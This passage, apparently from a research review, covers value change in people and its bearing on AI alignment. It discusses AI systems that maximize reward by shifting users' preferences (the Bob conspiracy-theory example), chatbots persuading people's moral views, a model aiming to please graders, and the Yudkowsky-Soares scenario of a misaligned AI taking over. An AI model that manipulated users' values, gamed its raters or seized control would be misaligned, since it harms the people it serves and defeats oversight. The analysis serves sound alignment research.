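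Stigler and Becker's model explains the later part of the student's progress, because listening builds skill and skill makes listening more enjoyable. It explains the first few months less well. If every concert bores her, an ordinary reward learner should lower its estimate of how rewarding concerts are and stop going. A defender of a fixed reward function therefore has to find some other reward that keeps her going to concerts, such as satisfying her curiosity or impressing musical friends. Callard would presumably not accept impressing friends as the full explanation, since a student who would be just as happy to impress them by knowing about wine isn't really trying to love music.

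In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Wolfson objects that Callard's aspirants have no actual desire for their pursuits, "only intellectual respect for them". Most people who come to love classical music probably like some of it from the start. If the student enjoys even a few bars of a symphony, ordinary reward learning can start from that enjoyment. Ruth's case is harder to explain this way, because giving up bacon offers no similar early pleasure.

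### Revising the standard itself

Deutsch thinks people create their own objectives through guessing and criticism, which is how the philosopher Karl Popper thought knowledge grows. Someone who copies another person making a fire has to guess what cutting grooves and gathering kindling are for. This takes creativity, because adjusting the probabilities of old guesses can't produce a new one. In his view, no test can certify an idea as true and no predetermined objective guides the search for better ideas, so someone like Ruth would judge whether a new value is an improvement by criticizing it.

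The last step is less secure than the others. A scientist may want the truth throughout a long career without having any test that guarantees finding it, so the lack of such a test doesn't show that the aim must change.

Deutsch also makes a historical claim that slightly supports the other side. He says that for hundreds of thousands of years, societies suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that everyone had the same aspiration, to get the rewards and avoid the punishments. This history is speculative, but if it is right, people who can create new aims can still spend their lives pursuing rewards set by others.

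To see what creating a standard might involve, suppose the argument Ruth read was about consistency. She already thought it would be wrong to treat dogs this way for a nicer breakfast, and the argument convinced her that pigs don't differ from dogs in any way that matters. She can't consistently hold both of these views and still think it is fine to treat pigs this way. But she could restore consistency by changing her mind about either pigs or dogs, so logic alone doesn't determine which view she should give up.

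Deutsch would say that Ruth decides by further guessing and criticism. A defender of a fixed reward function would say that something inborn, such as distress at an animal's cries, determines her choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser suggested a third possibility, that people may simply pick some of their values, as they pick one of several identical cans of soup.

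Deutsch's view doesn't predict what Ruth will decide, but evidence could still count against the claim that people's standards are open-ended. For example, researchers might find that a short list of inborn rewards predicts which moral arguments change people's minds, including arguments first made after the researchers wrote the list.

### Desires as rewards

According to Haas, the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, later joined by Nomy Arpaly, holds that states of the brain's reward system are the essence of desire, much as H₂O is the essence of water. On their view, to want something for its own sake, such as your father's happiness, is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward in your brain. Strong desires move people more than weak ones because they produce stronger reward signals, which have more influence on the part of the brain that controls movement.

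Schroeder's theory covers only things people want for their own sake, so it doesn't cover, for example, wanting to take the bus to help the environment. Haas proposes a broader theory, in which desiring something means assigning it either reward or expected value.

If Ruth now wants pigs not to suffer for its own sake, Schroeder's theory predicts that good news about pigs will act as a reward in her brain. Researchers could test this by letting people like Ruth choose between two symbols, one of which more often leads to a private message that a cruel farm has closed. They could then see whether people learn to prefer that symbol, and whether their brains respond to the messages as they do to unexpectedly gaining money. If Ruth had campaigned for pigs for years but her reward system had never responded to such news, the theory would imply that she didn't care about pigs for their own sake,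 and many people would reject the theory rather than accept that.

Even if Schroeder and Arpaly are right, they haven't shown that the reward function is fixed. News about pigs wasn't a reward for Ruth at 20 but is by 27, so their theory implies that what counts as a reward in her brain has changed. It uses "reward" much as the goal-based view in the first section does, and a nativist would still have to explain how inborn rewards led to this new one. Haas's theory is easier to reconcile with nativism, because the welfare of pigs could have gained expected value without becoming a reward itself. But it is hard to say what further reward Ruth expects from it.

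### Approval, real and imagined

In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes proposes a candidate for that further reward. He thinks people have an inborn "approval reward", which makes it pleasant when others seem to feel good about them and unpleasant when others seem to feel bad about them. The effect is strongest with friends and people they admire. Imagining someone's approval produces a weaker version of the same reward, and Byrnes suspects that a typical person may do this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. One result is pride. When someone important to Byrnes compliments one of his blog posts, he gets an urge to reread it. He thinks this is because he is half imagining that person reading and liking each paragraph.

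Byrnes uses approval reward to explain why people regard some of their desires as their own and others as mere urges. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and going for walks alone. If the people he admires praise the outdoors and make fun of reading, he will probably think of walking as what he really wants and of reading as a bad habit. If they admire well-read people instead, he will see it the other way round. According to Byrnes, this happens because thinking about oneself brings to mind how one looks to others, so the thought of a book may be pleasant even when the thought "me, reading in bed again" is not. Byrnes thinks such thoughts about oneself also determine what people use willpower for and what they would change about themselves if they could.

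This idea fits Ruth quite well. The thought of bacon still attracts her, but the thought of herself eating it has become unpleasant, so she wishes she didn't want it. The same idea could explain how Callard's student gets through a dull concert, if she enjoys being someone who goes to concerts.

Other researchers have proposed that pride is an inborn reward. In a 2018 article for UCSB, Estrada quotes the psychologist Daniel Sznycer, who describes pride as an internal reward that draws people towards acts that others value. Leda Cosmides, who worked on the same study, adds that people need to know what brings approval before they act. Imagining approval in advance would meet that need. Their proposal supports the existence of the reward more than it supports Byrnes's account of how people separate their desires from their urges.

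If Byrnes is right, Ruth should be more likely to give up meat if someone she admires has. Her resolve should weaken if she comes to admire people who look down on vegetarians. It should also weaken somewhat if she is sure nobody will find out what she eats, though perhaps not at once. Byrnes compares this to the anxiety people would feel sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, even if they knew it couldn't get out.

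Byrnes's account can also cover a vegetarian whose friends and family all eat meat. He says that people who seem to rebel against norms have almost always taken other norms from somewhere else. They may admire a historical figure, a character in a film or the ideal of being authentic. This is often true, but if any imagined person's approval can count as the explanation, no vegetarian could be a counterexample. Researchers could avoid this problem by first asking people whom they admire and then showing them the argument about pigs. If the answers didn't predict who gave up meat, but the quality of the argument made a large difference, approval would probably not be the main cause.

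Approval also can't easily explain how vegetarianism began. A commenter on Byrnes's essay raised a similar problem about punishing people who break norms, arguing that approval could keep the practice going but something else must have started it. Byrnes proposed in reply that people first react to things for reasons unrelated to approval, and others then learn what those reactions usually mean and begin to use them as signals.

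The first vegetarians may have felt sympathy for animals, which *Social drives 1* treats as a separate kind of reward. If sympathy depends partly on inborn detectors for things like faces and voices, people should feel it more easily for a cow than for a chicken. Yet some people give up chicken before beef because it takes many more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat. Sympathy may have led these people to think about animals, but it doesn't explain why they considered the number killed.

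### Discovering a value or acquiring one

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) and an earlier essay, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that people have beliefs about their own values and treat reward as evidence about those values. They take seriously that people sometimes say "I thought I wanted that" when they give up an old aim. Their view is close to de Font-Reaulx's idea that reward is evidence about basic value.

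Their main example is someone eating escamoles, a dish of edible ant larvae, for the first time.

| What happens | Reward signal | Estimated value of escamoles |
|---|---|---|
| The eater tastes them and enjoys them | Positive | Rises |
| The eater learns that they are ant larvae and imagines them squirming | Negative | Falls |
| The eater hears that they are very healthy | None | Rises, because the eater already values health |
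| The eater reflects that people have an inborn aversion to eating insects | None | Partly recovers |

Statisticians call the last step explaining away. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of nights, a sprinkler independently comes on during 50 percent, and either one wets the pavement. If the pavement is wet in the morning, the chance that it rained is 46 percent. If you then learn that the sprinkler was on, the chance falls back to 30 percent, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. In the same way, an inborn aversion to insects already accounts for the eater's disgust, so the disgust is weaker evidence that the eater doesn't value escamoles.

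Ruth can explain away her appetite for bacon in this way. People have an inborn liking for fat and salt, so her enjoyment is poor evidence that she values eating pigs. But she could just as well explain away her concern for pigs. Perhaps their squeals set off a response that evolved for human babies, in which case her distress is poor evidence too, and she can go back to eating bacon. One critic of the theory argued that two people could disagree about which rewards to count as errors and never find evidence that would settle it. Under the theory, their disagreement can be explained by different starting assumptions. If so, Ruth's starting assumptions explain much of why she became a vegetarian, and the theory doesn't yet explain where she got them.

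The theory does predict that learning where a feeling came from should change people's beliefs about what they value. If Ruth found out that a medicine had made her unusually sensitive to animals' distress, she should become less sure that she cares about pigs. Evidence that such information made no difference would count against the theory.

Byrnes, replying to Wentworth and Lorell, suggests a different account of how people decide which feelings to disown. Some drug users say the drug is awesome, while others say it is hijacking their brain. He thinks the difference is whether they like the thought of themselves taking it. If he is right, a person may first disapprove of a desire and only then conclude that it was never really theirs.

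Other critics doubt that there is anything to discover. One compares a person whose tastes mature to wine in a barrel, which doesn't turn into what it always was, and asks to see the utility function (the numerical ranking of outcomes) that someone had before they were born. Another points out that people also say things like "I used to care deeply about that" without implying that they were ever mistaken.

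Wentworth and Lorell compare a person's values to Harry Potter, who doesn't exist but whom readers can still learn about because the books describe him fairly consistently. Values are real in this sense if the person's rewards form a consistent pattern, and they needn't be a separate object somewhere in the brain. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the rewards might not be consistent, and that someone who doubts that values are real would then be right.

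They also offer a test for whether someone's values have changed or the person has discovered values they already had. The values have changed if two sets, one earlier and one later, describe the person's rewards more simply than a single set does. They count the effects of ageing and pregnancy as changes. But if a man thinks he wants power, then finds he is squeamish about trampling on other people to get it, and would have been squeamish all along, he has discovered a value he already had.

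Ruth could take the test by watching the same film of a pig farm at 20 and again at 27. If it upset her both times, she seems to have discovered something about herself that she had ignored. If it upset her only the second time, her values seem to have changed. But the argument she read in between may have changed what she noticed in the film, just as learning about the larvae changed how the eater felt about escamoles. Then the same values and a new belief could explain both reactions. As with other fixed functions, the claim that her values stayed the same rules something out only if we limit how complicated those values can be.

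People can also dread a change in their values that they expect. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that it will make him abandon his ideals. He asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if that happens. If he does grow conservative, he may say that he has found out what really matters to him. His younger self would have rejected that description, and it isn't obvious that the older man is the better judge.

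### What causes a value and what justifies it

Suppose Ruth gave up meat mainly because she admired a cousin who had done so. This wouldn't show that eating pigs is acceptable, since facts about her cousin have no bearing on how farms treat pigs. Similarly, even a sound argument against eating meat wouldn't explain why Ruth gave it up if her brother read the same argument and kept eating meat.

How she came to be convinced affects how far she should trust her conviction. If she would have taken up any cause her cousin favoured, even a bad one, her conviction is no evidence that the argument is sound, and she has good reason to check it again. If she would have rejected a bad argument, her conviction counts for more. Inborn rewards could help to produce either sort of person, so their role in her conviction doesn't show that it is mistaken. Someone who finds contradictions unpleasant, for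 example, may look harder for mistakes and reason better as a result.

The philosophers and the defenders of reward therefore disagree less than they seem to. Paul and Callard mainly ask whether it can be rational to choose or pursue a new value, while Byrnes asks what happens in the brain of someone who does. The pleasure of imagined approval might keep the music student in her seat, and Callard could still be right that she has a good reason to stay.

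Wentworth and Lorell come closer to combining the two questions, because they describe reward as evidence that bridges the gap between how things are and how they ought to be. But reward is at most evidence about what a particular person values. A man whose rewards consistently favoured cruelty could conclude by the same reasoning that he valued cruelty, but this would not make him any more justified in being cruel.

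## What goes wrong when an AI system models a person's preferences as one fixed function?

An AI assistant has to decide what to do while its user's values are changing, whereas a psychologist can explain the change afterwards. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant can't obey both instructions, and even a perfect record of everything Alice has ever wanted wouldn't show which one it should obey.

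The problem gets worse if the assistant can affect what Alice wants. Suppose its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction. During training, it may have learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than encouraging them to eat well. Alice would end up eating badly and pleased with her assistant, even though this would have horrified her at the start.

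Most methods of fitting AI systems to people's preferences leave out both difficulties, because they represent each person with a single unchanging reward function. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to what they call a Dynamic Reward MDP by adding a variable θ for the person's condition. This covers anything that affects how the person would judge the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores the step from state s to state s′ by action a. The rule

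T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of each possible next state and next condition. The system's action a can therefore change the person as well as the world.

Each of these reward functions can score any step, including steps that occur while the person is in another condition. This is realistic, since sober people often have firm views about what their friends should let them do when drunk. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

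### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either show him some or do nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system then does nothing, he goes back to disliking them.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the original Bob | 10 | −100 |
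| Score from the converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob would never want the system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he had become a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob would always want it to. No policy can be best for both of them, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Developers might score each step by what Bob thinks at the time. The first exposure then scores −100, because the original Bob hates it, and every later one scores 100. Over H steps, constant exposure scores −100 + 100(H − 1), and doing nothing scores 10H.

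| Number of steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for constant exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If the system plans three or more steps ahead, its best policy is to convert Bob. Some real recommender systems have a similar objective, because developers use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over a long period. Each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, including anything earlier recommendations led them to want.

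The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Carroll and colleagues consider a person who has two possible conditions and can't return from the second to the first. They prove that if the system can get a higher average score from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then changing the person is the best policy for a system that plans far enough ahead. Any score lost in making the change is limited, while the gain continues at every later step.

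Making the system plan only a step or two ahead would protect Bob, but it can cause other kinds of influence. In another of the paper's examples, a reader enjoys clickbait at first and then becomes disillusioned with everything the system recommends. A system that plans only one step ahead recommends clickbait, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it because it accounts for the later disillusionment. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

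The scores in Bob's example are open to dispute, including by Bob himself before and after his conversion. If the original Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, −100,000 would arguably be a more realistic score for the first exposure, and the rewards after conversion would take a very long time to make up for it. The converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and the original Bob could respond to that. Adding the scores together also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute even for a single person at different times.

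### Serving only the original person

Developers could instead score everything by the preferences Bob had when they first measured them. The highest-scoring policy would then be to leave him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the highest-scoring policy would be to keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he lost interest, the system would try to revive it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again every few months might not help, because if he was still seeing conspiracy theories every day, he would probably ask for more.

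Lock-in can be harmful even if nothing was wrong with the original preferences. An assistant that learned the new father's preferences a year before his daughter was born would keep setting aside time for a hobby he no longer cares about and declining invitations from friends with toddlers.

Serving a person's original preferences can also give a system reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he did, he would hate it. Making him a poet and keeping him at it is the best policy under his original preferences, but under his new ones it would score −10 at every step for the rest of his life.

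Scoring by original preferences roughly corresponds to what Parfit called the present-aim theory, on which people should act on the aims they have now and give no special weight to the aims they will have later. On the rival self-interest theory, people should do whatever will be best for them in the long run. This is harder to turn into an objective for a machine, because the theory doesn't specify what "best" means for someone whose standards will change. Parfit's young Russian socialist, in the previous section, wanted his wife to side with his younger self over his older one. An assistant in her position would also have to choose between the two. It couldn't avoid the choice by judging his life as a whole, from no particular time, which Parfit thought was impossible in practice because people always evaluate their lives from some moment within them.

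### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. All eight have serious flaws.

| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's preferences at that step | The system converts Bob |
| Final reward | Every step by the person's preferences at the end | The system converts Bob even if there is only one step |
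| Initial reward | Every step by the person's first preferences | The system locks in a conspiracy theorist or makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | The system still makes Derek a poet, and can't aim to improve on how his preferences would have developed |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the system must leave the person's preferences to develop as they would have without it | The system can do very little |
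| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by the person's current preferences | The system serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | The system may follow only policies that every possible self likes at least as much as inaction, and chooses one that no other permitted policy improves on for one self without harming another | The only permitted policy is often to do nothing |

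The final-reward objective gives a system even more incentive to influence people than real-time reward does. The reason for using it is that people often judge things better in hindsight, but it leaves out every objection they had beforehand. Exposing Bob to conspiracy theories once would score 100 under the preferences he has after being converted, while leaving him alone would score only 10 under his original preferences.

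Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can score well by flattering them or withholding information. The match is only approximate, because if each reply counts as a single step, the training looks more like the myopic objective.

ParetoUD ("UD" stands for unambiguous desirability) comes closest to a rule people already use for one another. L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudging people towards a choice is legitimate if they later judge that the choice left them better off. Richard Pettigrew pointed out that the nudge might have manipulated that judgement, and suggested asking whether the people nudged would approve both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to long series of actions. Showing Bob conspiracy theories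 fails the test because he would object beforehand.

It also rules out some influence that many people would welcome. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Bob's case has exactly the same numbers. Many of us would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only these numbers can recommend both.

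Diana's case seems to differ from Bob's because she can understand in advance what exercise will do to her mood, while he changes because he comes to believe false things. A designer could try to include such facts in the model, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the relevant ones for a system that talks to people about everything. Diana could also decide for herself by telling the trainer on a good day to nudge her on bad ones. That would probably work well for exercise, but Alice did the same with food, and her earlier instruction doesn't settle what her assistant should do when she changes her mind.

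### Why a larger state doesn't settle whose preferences count

Modellers could describe Bob with a fixed function by including his condition in the state, as they can with a thirsty animal. The function would assign −100 to a conspiracy theory in one condition and 100 in the other.

This function is fine as a description of Bob. But if developers told an AI system to maximize it, each step would be scored by Bob's condition at the time, so the system would convert him. The developers could choose another objective, but Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective can also be written as a fixed function. The state has to include the whole history so far, and the reward is 0 until the end, when the system receives the total that the objective gives to that history. Because a fixed function can represent any answer to the question of whose preferences should count, choosing to use one doesn't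 answer that question.

The question hardly arises for hunger, because a woman who wants lunch at noon but not at two would agree at both times that people should feed her when she is hungry and stop when she is full. Bob's two selves, by contrast, disagree about what the system should do in the same situation.

### Mistaking means for ends

Even if a person's preferences never changed, a system that represented them with one function could mistake things the person wants as means for things they want as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an assistant that sees its user choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she prefers their taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she hates vegetables and eats them for her health.

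The first explanation is about reward and the second is about value. A robot that confused the two might grind coffee beans all day and never make coffee.

A common way of learning reward functions from people invites this confusion. People watch pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and pick the one they prefer, and the learning method assumes that they pick the clip with more reward in it. But people also consider what a clip is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by

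the rewards during the clip + the value of the state where it ends

and work out what the method would then learn. Suppose that every comparison is between two single moves from the same starting point, that the comparisons link all the states, and that there is unlimited data. The method will then learn the value function, plus some constant, and treat it as the reward function. With longer clips it learns a mixture of the two.

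They show how damaging a mixture can be with a very simple environment. An agent starts in a place where nothing happens and which it can rarely leave. When it does leave, it reaches a midpoint with a reward of −1. From there it can go on to a goal with a large reward, and then it returns to the start. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the start succeeds 1 percent of the time. A round trip then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99. Now suppose the learned reward function wrongly gives 5 for being at the midpoint, because people were pleased to see the agent get there.

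| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep making round trips | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the midpoint | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximizes the learned reward will stay at the midpoint forever, which is the worst it could do by the true reward. This would happen even if the learned reward for the midpoint were only 1, a hundredth of what the goal is worth. More generally, Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment, mixing any share of value into the reward, however small, will leave the agent stuck at the midpoint if the goal is rewarding enough and leaving the start is hard enough.

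Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the states people really want are hard to revisit and the steps towards them are easy to repeat. In a 2018 experiment, an agent learning to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for longer and longer. A cured patient stops coming, so a system that had learned to treat each short success as rewarding might keep setting one-minute exercises indefinitely. Its developers would surely notice and fix this, but the system might then get stuck on some other intermediate goal.

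The theorem is about one artificial environment, and reward functions learned from real people are unlikely to be such a neat mixture. Rewarding progress also isn't always harmful. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues published a way to add bonuses for progress without changing which policy is best. In effect, the agent loses as much for going backwards as it gains for going forwards, and gains nothing by standing still. But a designer has to add these bonuses deliberately, while the confusion in learned rewards is accidental.

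*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) traces the problem to utility functions, which only rank outcomes or give them numbers. Suppose Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A utility function can record that she values both being vaccinated and not having the flu, but it can't record that she values being vaccinated as a way to avoid the flu.

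De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating the value of an outcome as its value in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. If having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she thinks vaccination reduces her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent, the vaccination is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 to her. If she learns that she is immune, the vaccination is worth nothing to her, but a system that had recorded only the 6 would keep booking her vaccination appointments.

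Such a system would also do worse with new situations. Most of us have never had a chance to show that we don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, but anyone who knows that we care about our health can work it out. De Font-Reaulx argues that AI systems could predict many of our values in this way, including our attitudes to catastrophes that have never happened.

The argument is strongest against a utility function used alone. A reinforcement learning system that also models a person's beliefs about causes and effects could represent why Miriam wants the vaccine, and de Font-Reaulx accepts this. Recording reasons would also help with changing preferences, because many apparent changes in preference are changes in belief. When Miriam stops wanting the vaccine after learning that she is immune, she still wants to avoid the flu, so her assistant doesn't have to choose between her earlier and later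 preferences. But recorded reasons can go out of date. Someone who took up running to lose weight may now love it for its own sake, as Gordon Allport's idea of functional autonomy would predict, and an assistant that suggested a diet pill instead would misunderstand why they run.

### Do AI systems already change what people want?

A system with static alignment does the particular things people want today, while one with dynamic alignment does whatever they want at the time. Static alignment makes sense for a narrow task with a stable purpose, such as warning people away from buried nuclear waste. It is unattractive for a general assistant because people's moral views change, and some of the views they held when the training data was collected will have been wrong. If Ruth's assistant had learned her preferences when she was 20 and stayed fixed, it would still be ordering bacon when she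 was 27. But a system that keeps up with people's preferences may also have an incentive to change them, and the risk is greater if people are easy to influence.

Evidence suggests that AI systems can influence people's priorities, at least a little. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) randomly assigned 200 adults to four groups. Before writing advice about somebody's dilemma, people in three groups discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while people in the fourth read a fixed AI-generated answer. Talking with a model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards more personal values. Because the fourth group also read AI-written text, the conversation itself seems to have caused the shift.

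Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found longer-lasting effects when a chatbot tried to persuade people. Their 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for a lower rating if theirs was above 5 and a higher rating if it was below 5. The table gives average ratings for the 26 participants whom the chatbot pushed in both directions.

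| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgement | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Discussed something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so they probably didn't notice its influence. But the study is small, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even without persuasion. The neutral conversations couldn't reveal this tendency because ratings in that condition started near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation. Their experiment shows that a chatbot can shift moral judgements when someone instructs it to, but not that chatbots do so in ordinary use.

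A study of ordinary conversations is more relevant to the worry about lock-in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But even those who had wanted a human became more willing to choose an AI next time. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

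Some of these people may have learned that AI systems are better listeners than they had expected, just as someone who tries durian may learn that they like it. If so, their underlying values may not have changed. But the shift could still do harm if it left them with fewer friends, because they would then have more reason to turn to the AI. Measuring only how satisfied they were with the AI wouldn't reveal the loss of friends.

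In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) cite an experiment on an older platform, Facebook, in which people who gave it up before the 2018 US elections became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. They conclude that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should govern that influence rather than try to eliminate it. They criticize ParetoUD as likely to recommend inaction in many real situations. Their own proposal would let a system pursue a person's well-being within limits, such as not increasing conflict between the person's immediate wants and long-term values.

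Another of their limits is that the person should endorse the result at the end. Alone, this limit would have the same weakness as the final-reward objective, since the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Kanwal and Tran also want people's preferences to be well informed and protected from manipulation, which would probably rule out Bob's case. But those two conditions provide most of the protection, and they are the hardest to measure.

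Dynamic alignment still seems the better choice for a general assistant, provided that its training doesn't reward it for changing people. For example, developers could let an assistant adapt when its users change, but not reward it for satisfying a desire that it had produced and that the user would have rejected beforehand. Diana would then lose some useful nudges, and developers would need a way to tell which changes the assistant had caused.

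None of these studies shows that training has led a deployed system to change people's preferences because the new ones are easier to satisfy. Researchers could look for this by training one version of an assistant to maximize users' satisfaction over several months and another to maximize it within each conversation, then comparing the users of each version with people who used neither. If only users of the long-term version came to want things that were easier to provide, that would be good evidence of the problem in Bob's example.

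## Does the human case show how to give goals to learning systems?

Developers who train an AI system choose what to reward, but they can't directly choose the goals it develops. The example of the new father shows how much rewards and goals can differ. Natural selection favoured reproduction, his brain rewarded him for things like a baby's warmth, and he ended up wanting his daughter to be well. Researchers disagree about which step in this history most resembles AI training, so they also disagree about whether the history should worry or encourage developers.

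### Evolution or upbringing

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training to natural selection. Selection favoured reproduction alone for hundreds of millions of years, yet people use contraception. They conclude that developers shouldn't expect an AI system to have the goals they trained it to have. As Carlsmith (2025) reconstructs the rest of their argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, training will produce a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high scores. On this account, the world that best satisfied those drives would be worthless to people, and a superintelligent system could take over and create it.

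The comparison with human evolution is powerful because people's goals diverged from reproductive success even though nothing was wrong with that target. A developer who rewards the wrong thing can at least hope to find the mistake and fix it. The mismatch also mattered little until people could make reliable contraceptives. An AI system might similarly behave well until it became able to do something its developers had never tested.

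Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who developed shard theory, argued in 2022 that developers should study how individual people acquire values. A brain's reward system turns a newborn into an adult with particular values, and this has happened billions of times, whereas our species evolved only once. These adults often genuinely care about other people, and sometimes about strangers or animals.

Pope later added that the usual evolutionary examples compare the wrong things. A hunter-gatherer who never tasted ice cream and a modern person who loves it are separate learners who each started from scratch and learned from their own surroundings. The modern person loves ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding, so the learning worked as usual on different data. The example therefore doesn't show one learner behaving well in training and badly afterwards.

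That seems right about ice cream, but people also carry old values into new situations. The women who first took the pill had grown up without it. Their case shows that learned values can survive a large change in what people can do. Whether that is encouraging or worrying depends on whether the values are good.

The way training works favours Pope and Turner's comparison. Natural selection can change only genes, which can't directly target the neurons that will represent a friend or a grandchild. Training adjusts the connections inside one network, so it can strengthen whichever concepts led to a good answer. Carlsmith adds that people had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, while a language model learns the concepts of honesty and helpfulness early in training. But training can also strengthen the wrong concept. Although OpenAI's o3 presumably had a concept of helpfulness too,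 the later versions still aimed more at pleasing graders.

### Why people's rewards produce kindness

Pope and Turner's comparison is reassuring only if an AI system's rewards resemble a person's in the ways that matter. Byrnes accepts that brains learn from reward but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

Byrnes asks us to imagine seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue. We learn that the queue leads to ice cream and that Ahmed wants some. If we like ice cream, we may join him. But what we have learned gives us no reason to follow the rules of the queue for their own sake, or to care whether Ahmed is disappointed. Most people do care a little, which Byrnes attributes to inborn social rewards. Someone without those rewards could understand Ahmed perfectly and use that knowledge as a hunter uses knowledge of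 a deer.

Byrnes thinks a powerful agent trained on the usual kinds of reward would normally be like this. It would cooperate whenever that benefited it, and rewarding it for cooperating in those cases wouldn't make it cooperate in the rest. He mentions attempts to teach psychopaths empathy, which seem to have made them better at faking it.

His positive lesson is that a reward function for kindness is possible, because people have one. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues that if people can bring about a good future, AI systems similar enough to people could too. He doesn't know what code would make them similar enough. In April 2025 he wrote that nobody had a plan that gave strong reason to expect a safe result, although he thinks a solution probably exists.

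Human kindness is an inconsistent model to copy. A commenter on another of Byrnes's essays points out that for most of history people lived beside slaves without objecting. The commenter would rather be ruled by something with the morality of Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model, than by a randomly chosen person. Byrnes uses human kindness only as evidence that such motives can exist, and makes no claim about how common they are. But copying the human reward function wouldn't be enough, because developers would also need to know why it produces kind people in some cases and cruel ones in others.

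Language models complicate both comparisons, because they begin by imitating human writing. Byrnes explains that when a model sees that the next letter in a text is "a", training makes it more likely to write "a" in that context. For the model, seeing a behaviour is almost the same as acquiring it, whereas a child who watches someone skateboard learns what skateboarding looks like but takes it up only if they want to. A model can therefore pick up considerate habits from considerate people without any reward for kindness.

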